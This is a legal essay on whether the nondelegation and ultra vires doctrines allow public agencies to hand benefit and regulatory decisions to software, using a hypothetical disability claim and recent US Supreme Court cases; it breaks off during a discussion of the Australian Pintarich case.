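# Nondelegation and ultra vires doctrine as tests for lawful delegation of public decisions to AI

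## Delegated power and its limits: the background

The nondelegation and ultra vires doctrines limit what public bodies may do with their powers. The nondelegation doctrine, a rule of United States constitutional law, bars Congress from giving away its power to make law. Lawyers across the English-speaking world use "ultra vires", Latin for "beyond the powers", to describe an official act outside the authority that the law gave to whoever did it. Both doctrines start from the premise that a public body, unlike a private person, holds only the powers that law gives it.

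Courts developed these rules for ministers, customs collectors, boards and committees. Public agencies now also use software to sort, score and sometimes decide cases, often under statutes that never mention software. Sales (2025), a UK Supreme Court justice, pointed out in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, that legislators very often did not have automation in mind even when writing modern statutes. He also cited a 2024 survey by Britain's National Audit Office, which found that AI was not yet widely used in government bodies but that 70% of them were piloting and planning to use it.

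### A benefit claim, link by link

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker injures his back and claims a monthly disability benefit. The statute, also hypothetical, provides that the Commissioner of Benefits shall pay anyone whose condition prevents substantial work, and that the Commissioner shall decide each claim. A caseworker in a regional office receives the file and opens a program the agency licenses from a software company. The program shows "not eligible", and the agency sends a refusal with the Commissioner's printed signature.

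The power to refuse him starts with the Constitution. Article I gives Congress "All legislative Powers herein granted". The words "herein granted" limit Congress to the powers the Constitution grants, so a statute outside those powers is invalid before any agency applies it. Congress gives the Commissioner the power to decide claims through the benefits statute. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may leave her to apply the law and fill in its details, provided that the statute contains an intelligible principle, meaning enough guidance to steer and confine her choices. British courts have no equivalent check on Parliament, because no written constitution stands above it.

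The statute names the Commissioner, so she is the statutory decision-maker, but she cannot read every file herself. If she lets caseworkers decide in her place, she passes on a power that was given to her, which lawyers call subdelegation. Whether she may do so depends on the statute and on the general rules of the legal system. Under the British Carltona principle, a civil servant's decision counts in law as the minister's own, so the minister has not delegated anything. In Australia, a departmental secretary who receives a delegated power from a minister may not pass it on to an assistant secretary. Mistakes about subdelegation can go unnoticed for decades. Britain's Housing Corporation, a public body that funded social housing, delegated its functions without lawful authority for forty years, and Parliament had to pass an Act in 2006 to make the arrangement lawful retrospectively.

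The law is much less settled on whether a caseworker can pass a decision to a program. Sales warned against assuming that an authority which extends from a minister to her officials also extends to an automated system, or that a statutory power to delegate to a human being covers "delegation" to a machine. His quotation marks are apt, because using a program may not always be delegation. If the caseworker read the medical reports and used the program as a reference book, she may have delegated nothing, but if she pressed a button and posted the letter, the program did the work that the statute gave to a person.

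The software company is outside this chain of delegation. Nobody gave it power to decide claims, but its engineers may have chosen how the program tests for "substantial work" or set the score below which a claim fails. American law has a separate rule against private delegation, which means giving public power to a person or company outside government. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that government may take help from private parties only if they work under an agency that keeps "authority and surveillance" over what they do. Part of the worry is procedural. Agencies typically have to build a public record that a court can check, as Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power*, a commentary on Article I, points out, but private companies typically do not.

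Finally, the refusal itself may be unlawful even if every handover of power down to the caseworker was valid. Suppose the program marked the man down because of his postcode. The invented statute makes the benefit depend on his condition, and where he lives has no bearing on that. A refusal on that ground is ultra vires.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) considered a real chain of delegation, with no AI involved, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect contributions from telecommunications carriers for a fund that subsidises service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The FCC had appointed a private non-profit company to run the fund, and each quarter the company supplied estimates that the FCC used to calculate the charge. After the FCC announced the figure, it had fourteen days to revise it;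 otherwise, the figure took effect. For the first quarter of 2022, the charge was 25.2% of a carrier's projected revenue.

A federal appeals court declined to rule against either the handover from Congress to the agency or the one from the agency to the company by itself, but held that the two together violated the Constitution. The Supreme Court reversed. It examined each handover separately, found both lawful, and rejected the theory that they could be unlawful in combination. That is a good reason to examine each handover of authority to an AI system separately as well.

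### The maxim that a delegate may not delegate

The old Latin maxim *delegata potestas non potest delegari* means that a delegated power cannot be delegated. In the common law it belongs to the law of agency, the part of private law that covers people who act on behalf of others. In an 1815 English case, a ship's master had agreed to sell a woman's hats in the West Indies. He could not sell them there, so he sent them to someone else in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. The court ruled against him because the owner had placed her confidence in him personally, and he had no right to hand the goods to another.

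Duff and Whiteside (1929), in *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, traced the history of the maxim that delegated power cannot be delegated. Medieval commentators on Roman and church law applied it to judges who sat under a delegated jurisdiction. It entered English law partly through a misprint in Bracton, the great medieval treatise on English law. The 1569 printed text had *non* where all the good manuscripts have *nec*. The change turned a remark about the king keeping his own jurisdiction when he delegates it into a flat statement that nobody can delegate a delegated jurisdiction. The jurist Edward Coke had certainly read the passage and probably relied on it. A popular book of maxims repeated his words in 1753, and the American judge Joseph Story endorsed them in an 1839 treatise on agency.

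In practice, the rule was always narrower than the maxim. Story himself allowed an agent to delegate a task if the principal had authorized it, the job required it, or trade custom or the parties' own understanding permitted it. The older cases also contain no general ban on delegating "mere ministerial acts", which require no judgment or discretion. In the benefit claim, adding up the weeks since the injury is ministerial, but deciding whether a bad back prevents substantial work requires judgment. Duff and Whiteside summarize the rule as forbidding the re-delegation of a delegated power unless there is some reason for it.

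American judges extended the maxim that delegated power cannot be delegated again from private law to constitutions. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a two-cent-a-pound increase in the duty on barium dioxide, Chief Justice Taft wrote that the maxim belongs to the law of agency but has had wider application to American constitutions than in private law. On this view, the people are the principal and Congress is their agent, so Congress may not hand its powers to a substitute. Taft still upheld the duty. Duff and Whiteside found two further sources for the constitutional rule: the idea that a legislature holds its task on trust from the voters, and the separation of powers.

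Scholars still disagree about whether the founders accepted a nondelegation rule. Mortenson and Bagley (2021) argue in *Delegation at the Founding* that the Constitution, as first understood, contained no such rule. Gordon (2023) replies to them and other sceptics in *Nondelegation Misinformation*. The courts treat the rule as law despite this dispute.

### Whether the power could pass, and how far it reached

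In a nondelegation case, the challenger argues that the legislature could not delegate the power, at least not in those terms. In an ultra vires case, the challenger can accept that the delegation was valid and argue that the official exceeded it. Two recent Supreme Court decisions, both about raising money, show the difference.

In *Consumers' Research*, a nondelegation case, the challengers argued unsuccessfully that Congress could not let an agency raise revenue without fixing a rate or a cap. *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, concerned whether Congress had delegated a power at all. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 emergency statute that allows a president to "regulate" imports. Six justices held that the word does not cover tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency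 Economic Powers*). They noted that the statute lists eight other verbs, such as "investigate", "block" and "prohibit", and that none of them lets a president raise revenue. Congress had granted tariff powers in other statutes, expressly and with limits. The Court did not need to decide whether Congress could have granted the power Trump claimed.

Three of the six also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear statutory authority for decisions of vast economic or political significance, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. The three dissenters read "regulate" to include tariffs. Much ultra vires argument is similarly about how broadly to read a word.

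The two doctrines depend on each other. According to Justia's commentary, a valid delegation usually requires at least a statute that defines the official's field clearly enough for a court to tell whether he has stayed within it. Without some guidance from Congress, the court would have no standard for judging the official's act. An essay by a Yale law professor for the National Constitution Center would put more emphasis on checking officials' acts against the statute. It defends a "delegation" doctrine, under which Congress is the supreme lawmaker and officials must strictly observe the limits it sets.

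An agency can act ultra vires by using its power improperly, as well as by acting outside its subject, as a benefits office would if it issued fishing licences. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Arlington, Texas, et al. v. Federal Communications Commission et al* (2013), Justice Scalia wrote that Congress prescribes both an agency's power to act and how it is to act, so an agency goes beyond its powers in either case. Courts are different, since a judge with jurisdiction who gets the law wrong still issues a binding judgment. The Supreme Court has since overruled the doctrine of deference to agencies that *Arlington* applied, but Scalia's account of agency power does not depend on that doctrine. American lawyers also use "ultra vires" for a narrow type of lawsuit, available where no statute provides for review.

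Lawyers call an unlawful act void if it never had legal effect, and voidable if it stands until someone with the power to set it aside does so. The proper authority can ratify a voidable act.

### Rules, scores and prompts

"AI" covers systems that raise different legal problems. Sales distinguishes simple tools, such as a computerised decision tree that guides an official through a case step by step, from systems that learn from data and produce results that even their programmers may not foresee. Language models should be treated as a third category.

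A programmer who writes fixed rules as code turns the statute, or somebody's reading of it, into instructions. One instruction might be to refuse any claimant who has worked in the past month. The program applies it identically to everyone, including a man who tried one shift and collapsed. If the instruction misstates the statute, every refusal under it has the same flaw, but an official or a judge with help can read the instruction and compare it with the law.

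A trained model that scores or classifies contains no such line. Developers feed it thousands of past claims, a learning procedure finds patterns in them, and the model gives each new claim a number, say a 0.83 chance of being ineligible. People still choose which past claims the model learns from, which facts to include and where to put the cut-off, but nobody wrote down the rule that connects this man's file to his 0.83. A flaw in the old decisions can also carry over into the new ones.

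A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is trained on enormous amounts of text to produce text in response to a prompt. The caseworker pastes in the medical reports and asks whether the claimant qualifies, and the model returns a fluent answer with reasons. The answer may change if she rewords the question or asks it twice, and the reasons may not describe the computation that produced the answer. The closest thing to a rule is the instructions in the prompt, which the agency, the vendor or the caseworker may have written. Agencies can also combine the three, for example by using a language model to extract facts from a letter and fixed code to apply the eligibility test to them.

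### Advice, recommendation and automated decision

The same system can advise on a decision, recommend one or make it. It gives advice if it supplies material, such as a summary of the medical evidence or a flag that two dates conflict, without proposing an outcome. It makes a recommendation if it proposes an outcome that has no legal effect until an official adopts it. An automated decision is an official outcome that software produces with no human judgment in the individual case. Sales uses "automated decision-making" more broadly, to include digital tools that help people decide, so the term's meaning depends on the author.

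He also borrows common labels for the human's role. A human "in the loop" actively decides each case with the system's help. A human "over the loop" supervises the system without taking part in individual cases, and a human "out of the loop" does neither. On the narrow definition, the last two arrangements both produce automated decisions, even if a manager carefully monitors the monthly statistics.

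Real systems do not always fit a single category. The British Home Office used a tool that gave visa applications a risk rating, and the Department for Work and Pensions used an algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, the main British working-age benefit, to investigate. Formally, neither tool granted or refused anything, but according to Sales, the visa ratings had a significant effect on the outcome.

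### The questions in order

A lawyer, official or judge deciding whether a public body lawfully used an AI system can start at the top of the chain of delegation and work down. This order saves effort because a Commissioner who never validly received a power cannot pass it on to a caseworker or a program.

1. Did the legislature validly give the power to the agency or official in the first place?
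2. Can software make an official decision of this kind at all, or does the law call for a human being?
3. May the agency pass the power, or part of it, to an outside body or a contractor's system?
4. Who in fact made the decision, the official or the system?
5. Does the result stay within the statute, and did anyone exercise judgment where the law requires it, or did the agency treat a policy or a score as binding (which lawyers call fettering)?
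6. If the agency fails on any of these points, what can a court do, and what becomes of the decision and of others like it?

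## Whether the legislature has validly delegated the power

Challenges to a legislature's delegation of power usually fail. The Supreme Court has struck down delegations to the President or an agency for lacking an intelligible principle in just two cases, both in 1935. A statute about AI could still fail if it left an AI system to choose the intelligible principle, which Congress must supply itself.

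### The intelligible principle test

The test comes from *J. W. Hampton* (1928), a case about the import duty on barium dioxide. Congress had set the duty at four cents a pound and let the President raise or lower it by up to half, to equalise production costs between the United States and competing countries. Chief Justice Taft wrote that Congress does not give away legislative power if it lays down "an intelligible principle" and directs the official to conform to it. The President had little discretion in that case because, as Justice Gorsuch pointed out in his dissent in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), he could change the rate only within numerical bounds and only if he found specific facts.

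Guidance matters because an official who follows an instruction is executing a law, which is the executive branch's job even when it takes a good deal of judgment, while an official with no instruction has to invent the law before he can apply it. Justice Kavanaugh explained the test in roughly this way in his concurrence in *Consumers' Research*. He added that Congress has given presidents discretion since 1789, when it let the President make the regulations for paying pensions to wounded soldiers. The line is hard to draw because, as Justice Scalia conceded in 1989, no statute can be entirely precise, so the argument is always about degree.

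In later cases, courts applied the test by asking whether Congress had made clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. They also asked whether a court or a member of the public could tell if the agency had followed the law.

In 1935, the US Supreme Court struck down two delegations of power from Congress to the President. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, Congress had let the President bar the transport of petroleum products without setting any policy or criterion for whether, when or how to do so. In *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*, it had let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades and industries across the country, guided only by a statement of general aims, such as rehabilitating and expanding the economy.

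However, the legislature needs to give very little guidance. The Court has upheld powers to regulate in the "public interest", to set "just and reasonable" rates, and to stop companies from distributing voting power "unfairly or inequitably" among their investors. Judges read these phrases, which look almost empty on their own, together with the rest of the statute. In a broadcasting law, the "public interest" means the purposes of that law, not the public's welfare in general.

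*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) concerned the Environmental Protection Agency's duty to set air quality standards at levels "requisite to protect the public health". The Court read "requisite" to mean neither higher nor lower than necessary, and upheld the delegation. It also held that Congress must give an agency more guidance when it grants more power. Congress need give little if any guidance on how an agency defines "country elevator", a kind of grain store, but it must give substantial guidance on standards that affect the entire national economy. The Court also held that an agency cannot cure a defective delegation by adopting a narrower reading of its own power. The guidance has to come from Congress, which is important for software.

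The test came close to changing in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the Attorney General specify how a new registration law applied to sex offenders convicted before its passage, perhaps half a million people. Four of the eight justices who took part upheld the statute by reading it to require these offenders to register as soon as feasible, which left the Attorney General little to decide. Justice Alito gave them a fifth vote but said he would reconsider the Court's approach if a majority wanted to. Justice Gorsuch, joined by two others, wanted to replace that approach. He argued that Congress must make the policy choices itself, although it may let officials fill in details or find the facts on which a rule depends.

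### Why "sufficient" was guidance enough

The challengers in *Consumers' Research* argued mainly for a different test, under which a statute that raises revenue must contain a numerical limit, such as a rate or a cap. They also argued that the FCC's universal service fund, which supports affordable basic communications for everyone, failed even the usual test. Six justices rejected both arguments and three dissented.

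Each quarter the FCC worked out what carriers owed by a simple formula:

contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the carriers' total projected revenue

At the 25.2% factor in dispute, a carrier that expected $100 million in revenue for the quarter owed $25.2 million, and it could pass the cost on to its customers. The FCC devised this formula. Congress had set no rate or cap and required only that contributions be "sufficient" to support universal service.

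Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, first considered how much the FCC could collect. The challengers read "sufficient" as setting only a minimum, which would let the agency raise trillions. She read it as setting a maximum too. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and he orders 500 boxes of pizza, he has not followed your instructions.

Requiring the money to be sufficient does little to limit the FCC unless the statute also defines what the money is for. If the FCC could define universal service however it liked, it could collect as much as it liked. Kagan found the limits elsewhere in the statute. Congress had named the groups the fund was to serve and described the services it was to support. The services must be affordable, a substantial majority of residential customers must already subscribe to them, and they must be essential to education, public health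 or public safety. Congress had called universal service an "evolving level" of service, but the FCC still had to apply the same criteria as technology changed.

The majority also refused to make a special rule for taxes. Kagan observed that, under the challengers' numerical test, a law letting the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion would be valid, but a law that set tight limits only in words would not.

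Gorsuch agreed that the guidance Congress must give depends on the scope of the power. An agency may have wide leeway to design a tax stamp, he wrote, but it needs far more detailed instructions to regulate an industry. He thought taxation required some of the most detailed guidance, and that this statute came close to a blank check. He read it as a list of conflicting factors and principles with no instruction on how to weigh them. By his count, the fund's annual spending had nearly doubled after inflation since 1998, and the contribution factor had risen from under 4% to nearly 37%, partly because the carriers' revenue had shrunk. Kagan measured from 1999, when the new programmes were running, and found only a modest rise in spending, from $7.4 billion to $8.4 billion in constant dollars. Much of this disagreement comes from the one-year difference in baseline, so the figures are weak evidence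 for either side about what Congress had authorised.

The dissent's better argument was about the word "consider". Congress had told the FCC to "consider the extent to which" a service meets the criteria. Gorsuch took this to mean that the agency must think about each criterion but may then fund a service that fails some of them. The FCC had read the statute the same way for years. Kagan, writing for the majority, held that a service has to satisfy every criterion. Gorsuch accused her of rewriting the statute to save it, and the wording alone gives him some support. But the majority's reading is now the law, and it shows how American courts tend to try narrowing a doubtful delegation before they will strike it down.

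The majority declined to rule on two provisions that let the FCC fund "advanced" and "additional" services, because the challengers had made no argument specific to them.

Kavanaugh joined the majority partly because he thought other doctrines now address some of the concerns about broad delegation. Since 2024, when *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, courts have decided for themselves how far a delegation extends. Kavanaugh worried more about independent agencies, whose heads the President could not freely remove, and suggested either ending that protection or applying a stricter nondelegation test to those agencies. The Court has since ended much of the protection. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the main precedent for such agencies (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's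 Fourth Settlement*). This weakens the case for a separate, stricter test.

### Major questions

A court can also avoid the constitutional problem by holding that Congress never delegated the power at all. The major questions doctrine makes that easier, on the theory that Congress does not usually hand over vast powers by implication.

In 2022, for example, the Court refused to read a duty to ensure "safe and healthful working conditions" as authority to impose a vaccine mandate on 84 million people. In 2023 it refused to read a power to "waive or modify" the rules of student aid programmes as authority to cancel $430 billion of debt. The wording could be read to cover both actions, but the justices thought it implausible that Congress had meant it to.

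The doctrine had a more mixed reception in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court's 6–3 tariff decision. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it. That part of the opinion therefore lacks a majority, and the binding reasons concern the statute's ordinary meaning.

Roberts noted that no president had used the 1977 emergency statute to impose a tariff in almost half a century. When Congress did delegate tariff powers, it used words like "duty" and attached limits, such as one statute's 15% cap and 150-day time limit. He also pointed to the enormous stakes, since the government itself cited projections that the tariffs would cut the deficit by $4 trillion. Roberts wrote that there is "no major questions exception to the major questions doctrine" and refused the exceptions the government wanted for emergencies and foreign affairs.

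How this bears on AI is uncertain. Suppose the Commissioner of Benefits relies on a power to "adopt suitable procedures" to replace every caseworker in the country with software. A challenger could point to the lack of precedent, the millions of people affected and the vagueness of "suitable procedures". The Commissioner could answer that the cases so far have concerned new powers over the public, such as mandates and tariffs, while she is only changing how her agency does a job Congress plainly gave it. She probably has the better argument if the rules of entitlement stay the same. Her argument is weaker if the system also settles matters the statute left open, such as how much people receive. A judge could also rule against her without relying on the doctrine, by holding that "procedures" means forms and hearings.

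### Two imagined clauses

Congress can remove most of that doubt by writing about automation expressly. Then the intelligible principle test applies to what it wrote.

A statute might provide: "The Secretary may use automated systems to decide claims under section 5." In this example, section 5 entitles a person to a monthly payment if a medical condition has prevented substantial work for six months. The general policy is to support people who cannot work because of their health, and the boundaries are a medical cause, a degree of incapacity and a period of time. A court with the medical file can tell whether a refusal was right. All of this holds whether a caseworker or a program handles the claim, because both must apply the criteria in section 5.

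This clause probably passes. It is far more specific than "public interest", and it covers one benefit rather than the national economy. It might even satisfy Gorsuch's approach in *Gundy*, since whether a bad back has kept someone from working is largely a question of fact. A challenger could cite *Panama Refining* and object that "may" gives the Secretary no criterion for when to automate. But in *Panama Refining* the President's unguided choice determined what people could lawfully do. Here the Secretary chooses a method, and nobody's entitlement depends on that choice, at least formally. If the method makes many mistakes, claimants can object on other grounds, chiefly that the procedure was unfair.

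A statute might provide that "benefits shall go to those the system finds deserving" and give no other criteria. The most obvious defect is the word "deserving", which could refer to poverty, illness, past contributions, military service or good character. Each would make for a different welfare programme, and choosing between them is clearly a matter of legislative policy. A court would try to rescue the clause, as the justices did in *Gundy*. If the Act were called the Disabled Miners Relief Act and opened with findings about lung disease, the court might use them to define "deserving". Without such context, it would have no basis for giving the word a narrower meaning.

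The words "the system finds" make the "deserving" clause worse because they let the system's output decide who qualifies. A claimant under section 5 can show that the system was wrong by proving that his condition did prevent work. Under the "deserving" clause, he qualifies if and only if the system picks him, so the output cannot be wrong, and no court or member of the public could tell whether anyone had followed the law.

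The clause also names no official to build or buy the system, pick its training data and decide what it should look for. In practice, whoever does this would write the law of the programme. If that person works for a software company, the rule against private delegation also applies.

Changing "the system" to "the Secretary" would help only a little. The Secretary would be accountable, because she could explain her choices and the President could dismiss her, but she would still have no principle to follow. She could publish sensible regulations defining "deserving", but after *Whitman* an agency's own rules cannot repair a delegation that lacked guidance when Congress made it, and the same must be true of an agency's own code.

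### Code as an intelligible principle

*Regulating by Robot* (Coglianese and Lehr 2017) makes the most developed argument that machine learning raises no nondelegation problem. The paper predates modern language models and discusses systems that learn to predict an outcome from data. Such a system needs an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. Training adjusts the model to make the score as good as possible. In a benefits system, the score might be the share of past claims that the model classifies correctly.

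Their argument starts from the low legal bar. An intelligible principle is a goal that guides an agency, and an objective function is a goal in mathematical form. If a goal as loose as acting in the public interest satisfies the Constitution, so must one precise enough for a computer to maximise. They also think that a Congress that deliberately authorised machine learning would probably understand that the system needs a goal, and so would be more likely than usual to provide a clear one. Their short companion essay in The Regulatory Review, *Adjudicating by Algorithm, Regulating by Robot*, says more bluntly that coded goals "will certainly satisfy" the test.

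They add that software measures and does not legislate. A food safety official who uses a thermometer to find the best temperature for storing fish has not delegated anything to the thermometer. Their legal example is a 2004 appeals court case, *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC*. The FCC had relied on audience figures from a private company, Arbitron, to apply its limits on how many radio stations one owner could hold in a market. The court found no improper delegation, because Arbitron only measured the market and the FCC still decided what served the public interest.

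Coglianese and Lehr took the idea a long way. They imagined the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace safety agency, choosing a regulation by simulation:

1. Officials write a set of possible rules and a formula for the result they want.
2. A program simulates the employers, and each simulated employer learns how to respond to a rule in the way that maximises its profit.
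3. A simulated version of the agency tries out each rule and selects the one whose predicted effects score best.

In their view, an agency could let such a system issue the winning rule immediately without violating the nondelegation doctrine, because people would have written the options and the goal and could change them or switch the system off. They admitted that officials may be unable to check a very fast system before it acts, and that regulators will often lack the data for a realistic simulation.

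Much of this is convincing. It shows that a computer's involvement does not by itself make a delegation unconstitutional, and it fits the section 5 clause well. But the argument conflates Congress's guidance with the objective function. The Constitution requires a principle from Congress, while agency staff or a contractor will normally write the objective function. The delegation is valid before anyone writes code if Congress gave adequate guidance, and precise code cannot make up for inadequate guidance, for the reason given in *Whitman*. Coglianese and Lehr connect the two by assuming a thoughtful Congress, but the "deserving" clause is a case where that assumption fails.

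The comparison with a thermometer has the same limit, because a system cannot measure how deserving people are until somebody has decided what "deserving" means. Fish, by contrast, have a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, and a second thermometer can show that the first is wrong. Whether a back injury prevents substantial work is harder to measure, but an answer can still be right or wrong.

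After the constitutional question, they considered whether an existing statute lets an agency head rely on machine learning. They expected courts to defer to the agency's reading of the statute, but warned that this might change. The Supreme Court has since overruled the doctrine requiring that deference, in *Loper Bright*. An agency now has to persuade a judge that its reading is correct, not just reasonable.

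### Proxy targets and weights

Even when the statute sets good criteria, developers often cannot train a model on them directly. The test in Section 5 is whether a medical condition has prevented substantial work, which no database records. A database may record whether a caseworker approved the claim, or whether the claimant was back on a payroll within a year. Developers pick one of these as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the statutory criterion.

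Even a precise objective function can use a proxy that differs from the statutory test. A model trained on past approvals learns what caseworkers did, including any habit of disbelieving people with back pain. A model trained on returns to work learns that single parents with rent to pay go back early, and may classify them as fit when they are only desperate for money.

Whether this is a nondelegation problem depends on who chose the proxy and what Congress wrote. If Congress provided that benefits go to people unlikely to return to work within a year, return to work is the legal standard, even if it is unwise. If Congress wrote section 5 and the agency trained its model on payroll records, Congress delegated validly, but the agency may have strayed from the statute, which is an ultra vires question. Under the "deserving" clause, the proxy is the only standard, so whoever selected it made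 the law, which the nondelegation doctrine forbids.

Weights raise a similar issue. A benefits system makes two kinds of mistake: it refuses people who qualify and pays people who do not. Reducing one usually increases the other. Let *k* be the number of times worse it is to refuse an eligible person than to pay an ineligible one, and let *p* be the model's estimate of the chance that a claimant is ineligible. Paying him then has an expected cost of *p*, and refusing him has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*). Refusal is the cheaper course when

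*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

The warehouse worker with the injured back had a score of 0.83. If *k* is 4, the cut-off is 0.80 and the system refuses him. If *k* is 9, the cut-off is 0.90 and the system pays him. His medical file and the model are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on a judgment about how bad it is to leave a disabled man without money, compared with the waste of paying someone who could work.

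Congress may have made that judgment. If the statute requires payment whenever a claimant is more likely than not to qualify, the cut-off is 0.5 and *k* has to be 1. Often Congress has not made it, and someone at the agency or the vendor picks a number. That does not make the delegation invalid under current law. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the FCC might have to choose between a larger subsidy for each person and a smaller one for more people, and treated this as an ordinary policy judgment in carrying out a statute. Officials have always made such trade-offs, mostly without writing them down. Coglianese and Lehr are right that code makes the trade-offs explicit, if only in a file that someone could inspect.

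The coder may also have to settle what the statute means. Kagan and Gorsuch, for example, disagreed over the word "consider". In a program, Kagan's reading would make each criterion a constraint, so a service with too few subscribers would be excluded however good it is for schools. Gorsuch's reading would make the criteria terms in a weighted sum, so a high score on education could make up for a low one on subscriptions. The two programs would fund different services. An engineer who picked the weighted sum because it was easier to train would have adopted the reading that lost 6–3 in the Supreme Court.

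The law is most likely to tighten for delegations that involve large trade-offs over important powers. Courts already require more guidance for greater powers, and three justices thought the FCC's unweighted list was too loose for a tax. A cautious drafter would put the most consequential weights, or a rule for setting them, in the statute.

### Borrowing the doctrine for AI governance

Some recent writers use these cases as a model for new rules about AI, including rules for bodies that the nondelegation doctrine does not bind. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares AI systems to agencies because both may know more than their supervisors and both may drift from their assigned purpose. He suggests that anyone who delegates governance work to an AI should give it the equivalent of an intelligible principle and confine it to specific tasks.

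One of his examples is an AI company deciding how capable a model must be before it undergoes a full safety evaluation. Under clear guidance, an AI could do the research and propose a threshold, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. For the most serious matters, such as critical risk thresholds or autonomous weapons, he would have humans design the rules or closely supervise the AI that does. He takes this from the major questions doctrine, though the fit is loose, because that doctrine lets Congress delegate important matters as long as it does so clearly.

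Caputo would also require AI systems to give reasons, as agencies must. An agency has to give its true reasons, not a justification it made up afterwards. This standard is hard for a language model to meet because its stated reasons may not match the computation behind its answer. Caputo hopes that methods for inspecting a model's internal workings will solve this problem and might eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about a human official's motives. He presents all of this as preliminary.

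*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) proposes a stricter limit, a "Non-Delegable Core" of decisions that no algorithm may make, however capable it becomes. The core covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, exercise coercive power, have irreversible consequences or require moral judgment in context. This is a claim about legitimacy, and existing American nondelegation doctrine does not support it. Under the intelligible principle test, Congress must guide the use of the power it delegates, and greater powers require more guidance. In *Consumers' Research* the majority refused to create a special rule even for taxation, one of Congress's greatest powers. A legislature could adopt the core by statute, but it would first have to narrow the categories, because almost any refusal of a benefit could involve moral judgment in context.

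Caputo's 2026 article addresses the more practical problem that systems change after Congress has acted. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each system they use, recording its purpose, tests and versions. He also proposes a "material-model-change trigger", a standard for deciding when an update to a system amounts to amending the rule it applies and so requires a new public process.

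The trigger would work differently under the two imagined clauses. When the Secretary installs a new model to decide claims under section 5, the legal standard Congress set does not change, and the question is whether the new model applies it better or worse. Under the "deserving" clause, a software update could change overnight who is entitled to public money, and a public process would not cure that, because Congress would still have supplied no standard.

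## Whether software can make an official decision

Even if Congress validly gave the Commissioner of Benefits the power to decide claims, the warehouse worker can object that she never decided his, because a program showed "not eligible" and nobody considered his file. His objection depends on whether the law treats the program as a tool that an official used, a delegate that received power from the Commissioner, or something that cannot make a legal decision at all. Sales advised public bodies to settle whether they have the legal power to decide this way before they adopt such a system, but most statutes do not specify whether they do.

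### Tool, delegate or neither

On the tool view, software no more makes an official decision than a calculator decides a tax bill. The official who sets up a program has decided how the law applies to everyone it covers, and each output applies her decision to one person. Sales (2024), in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, gave a strong version of this argument. An authority that installs a system has arranged its decisions in advance for an indefinite number of cases, so they remain the authority's decisions even when the system produces them later. He concluded that "the will of the computer is the will of the authority," and offered this as a position courts could adopt to stop public bodies from disowning their machines' outputs. Coglianese and Lehr's comparison of software to a thermometer is a similar argument.

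The argument works well for fixed rules. An instruction to refuse anyone who has worked in the past month reflects what its author wanted, even if she never hears of the people refused. The argument works less well for a trained model, because nobody at the agency chose the pattern that produced the warehouse worker's 0.83. The agency wanted a system, but that hardly means it wanted this refusal. The argument also confuses responsibility with power. Sales compares a public body's responsibility for its AI to vicarious liability, the rule that makes an employer pay for a driver's crash. But the employer pays even though it never authorised the crash, and an agency can likewise be responsible for an output that it had no power to let a machine produce.

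The program is better described as a delegate when nobody looks at the file, because it then makes the choice that the Commissioner was meant to make. If it is a delegate, she needs legal authority to pass her power on to it. Daly, in *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a summary of his work on automation and administrative law, thinks concern about this authority explains why the British and Canadian legislatures have expressly authorised computer decisions in some fields. Sales draws a further limit from the law on outsourcing. Some public functions are legitimate only if a human being performs them, and a government that may not give such a function to a contractor should not give it to software either.

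A program is hard to treat as a delegate because a delegate must be able to hold power. A deputy can refuse an instruction, ask for advice, explain herself to a court and lose her job. A program has no legal personality and can do none of this in any sense the law recognises. Statutes that permit delegation also usually name who may receive the power, such as "an officer of the department", and a program is not an officer. Treating programs as delegates would therefore in practice make nearly every automated decision unlawful unless a statute specifically allows it. That result may be right, but calling the program a delegate does not explain it very well.

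Finally, a decision may be something only a mind can make. That conclusion is hard to avoid under some statutes, which give a power to a minister who is "satisfied" of something or has formed an "opinion". If nobody was satisfied, the condition for using the power was never met. Sales also argues from fairness that part of the value of a hearing is the experience of being listened to by another person.

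Taken strictly, this view is too broad. Agencies already send out large numbers of computer-generated notices that no official has considered individually. If none of these notices records a decision, many people have paid taxes and drawn pensions without any decision having been made. The view also lets an agency disown its own letters, as happened to an Australian taxpayer named Joseph Pintarich.

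### Pintarich and the letter nobody read

The leading case is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about A$821,000 in tax and about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. The Commissioner of Taxation had statutory power to do so if satisfied, for example, that special circumstances made it fair, and an officer in Hobart had authority to exercise that power.

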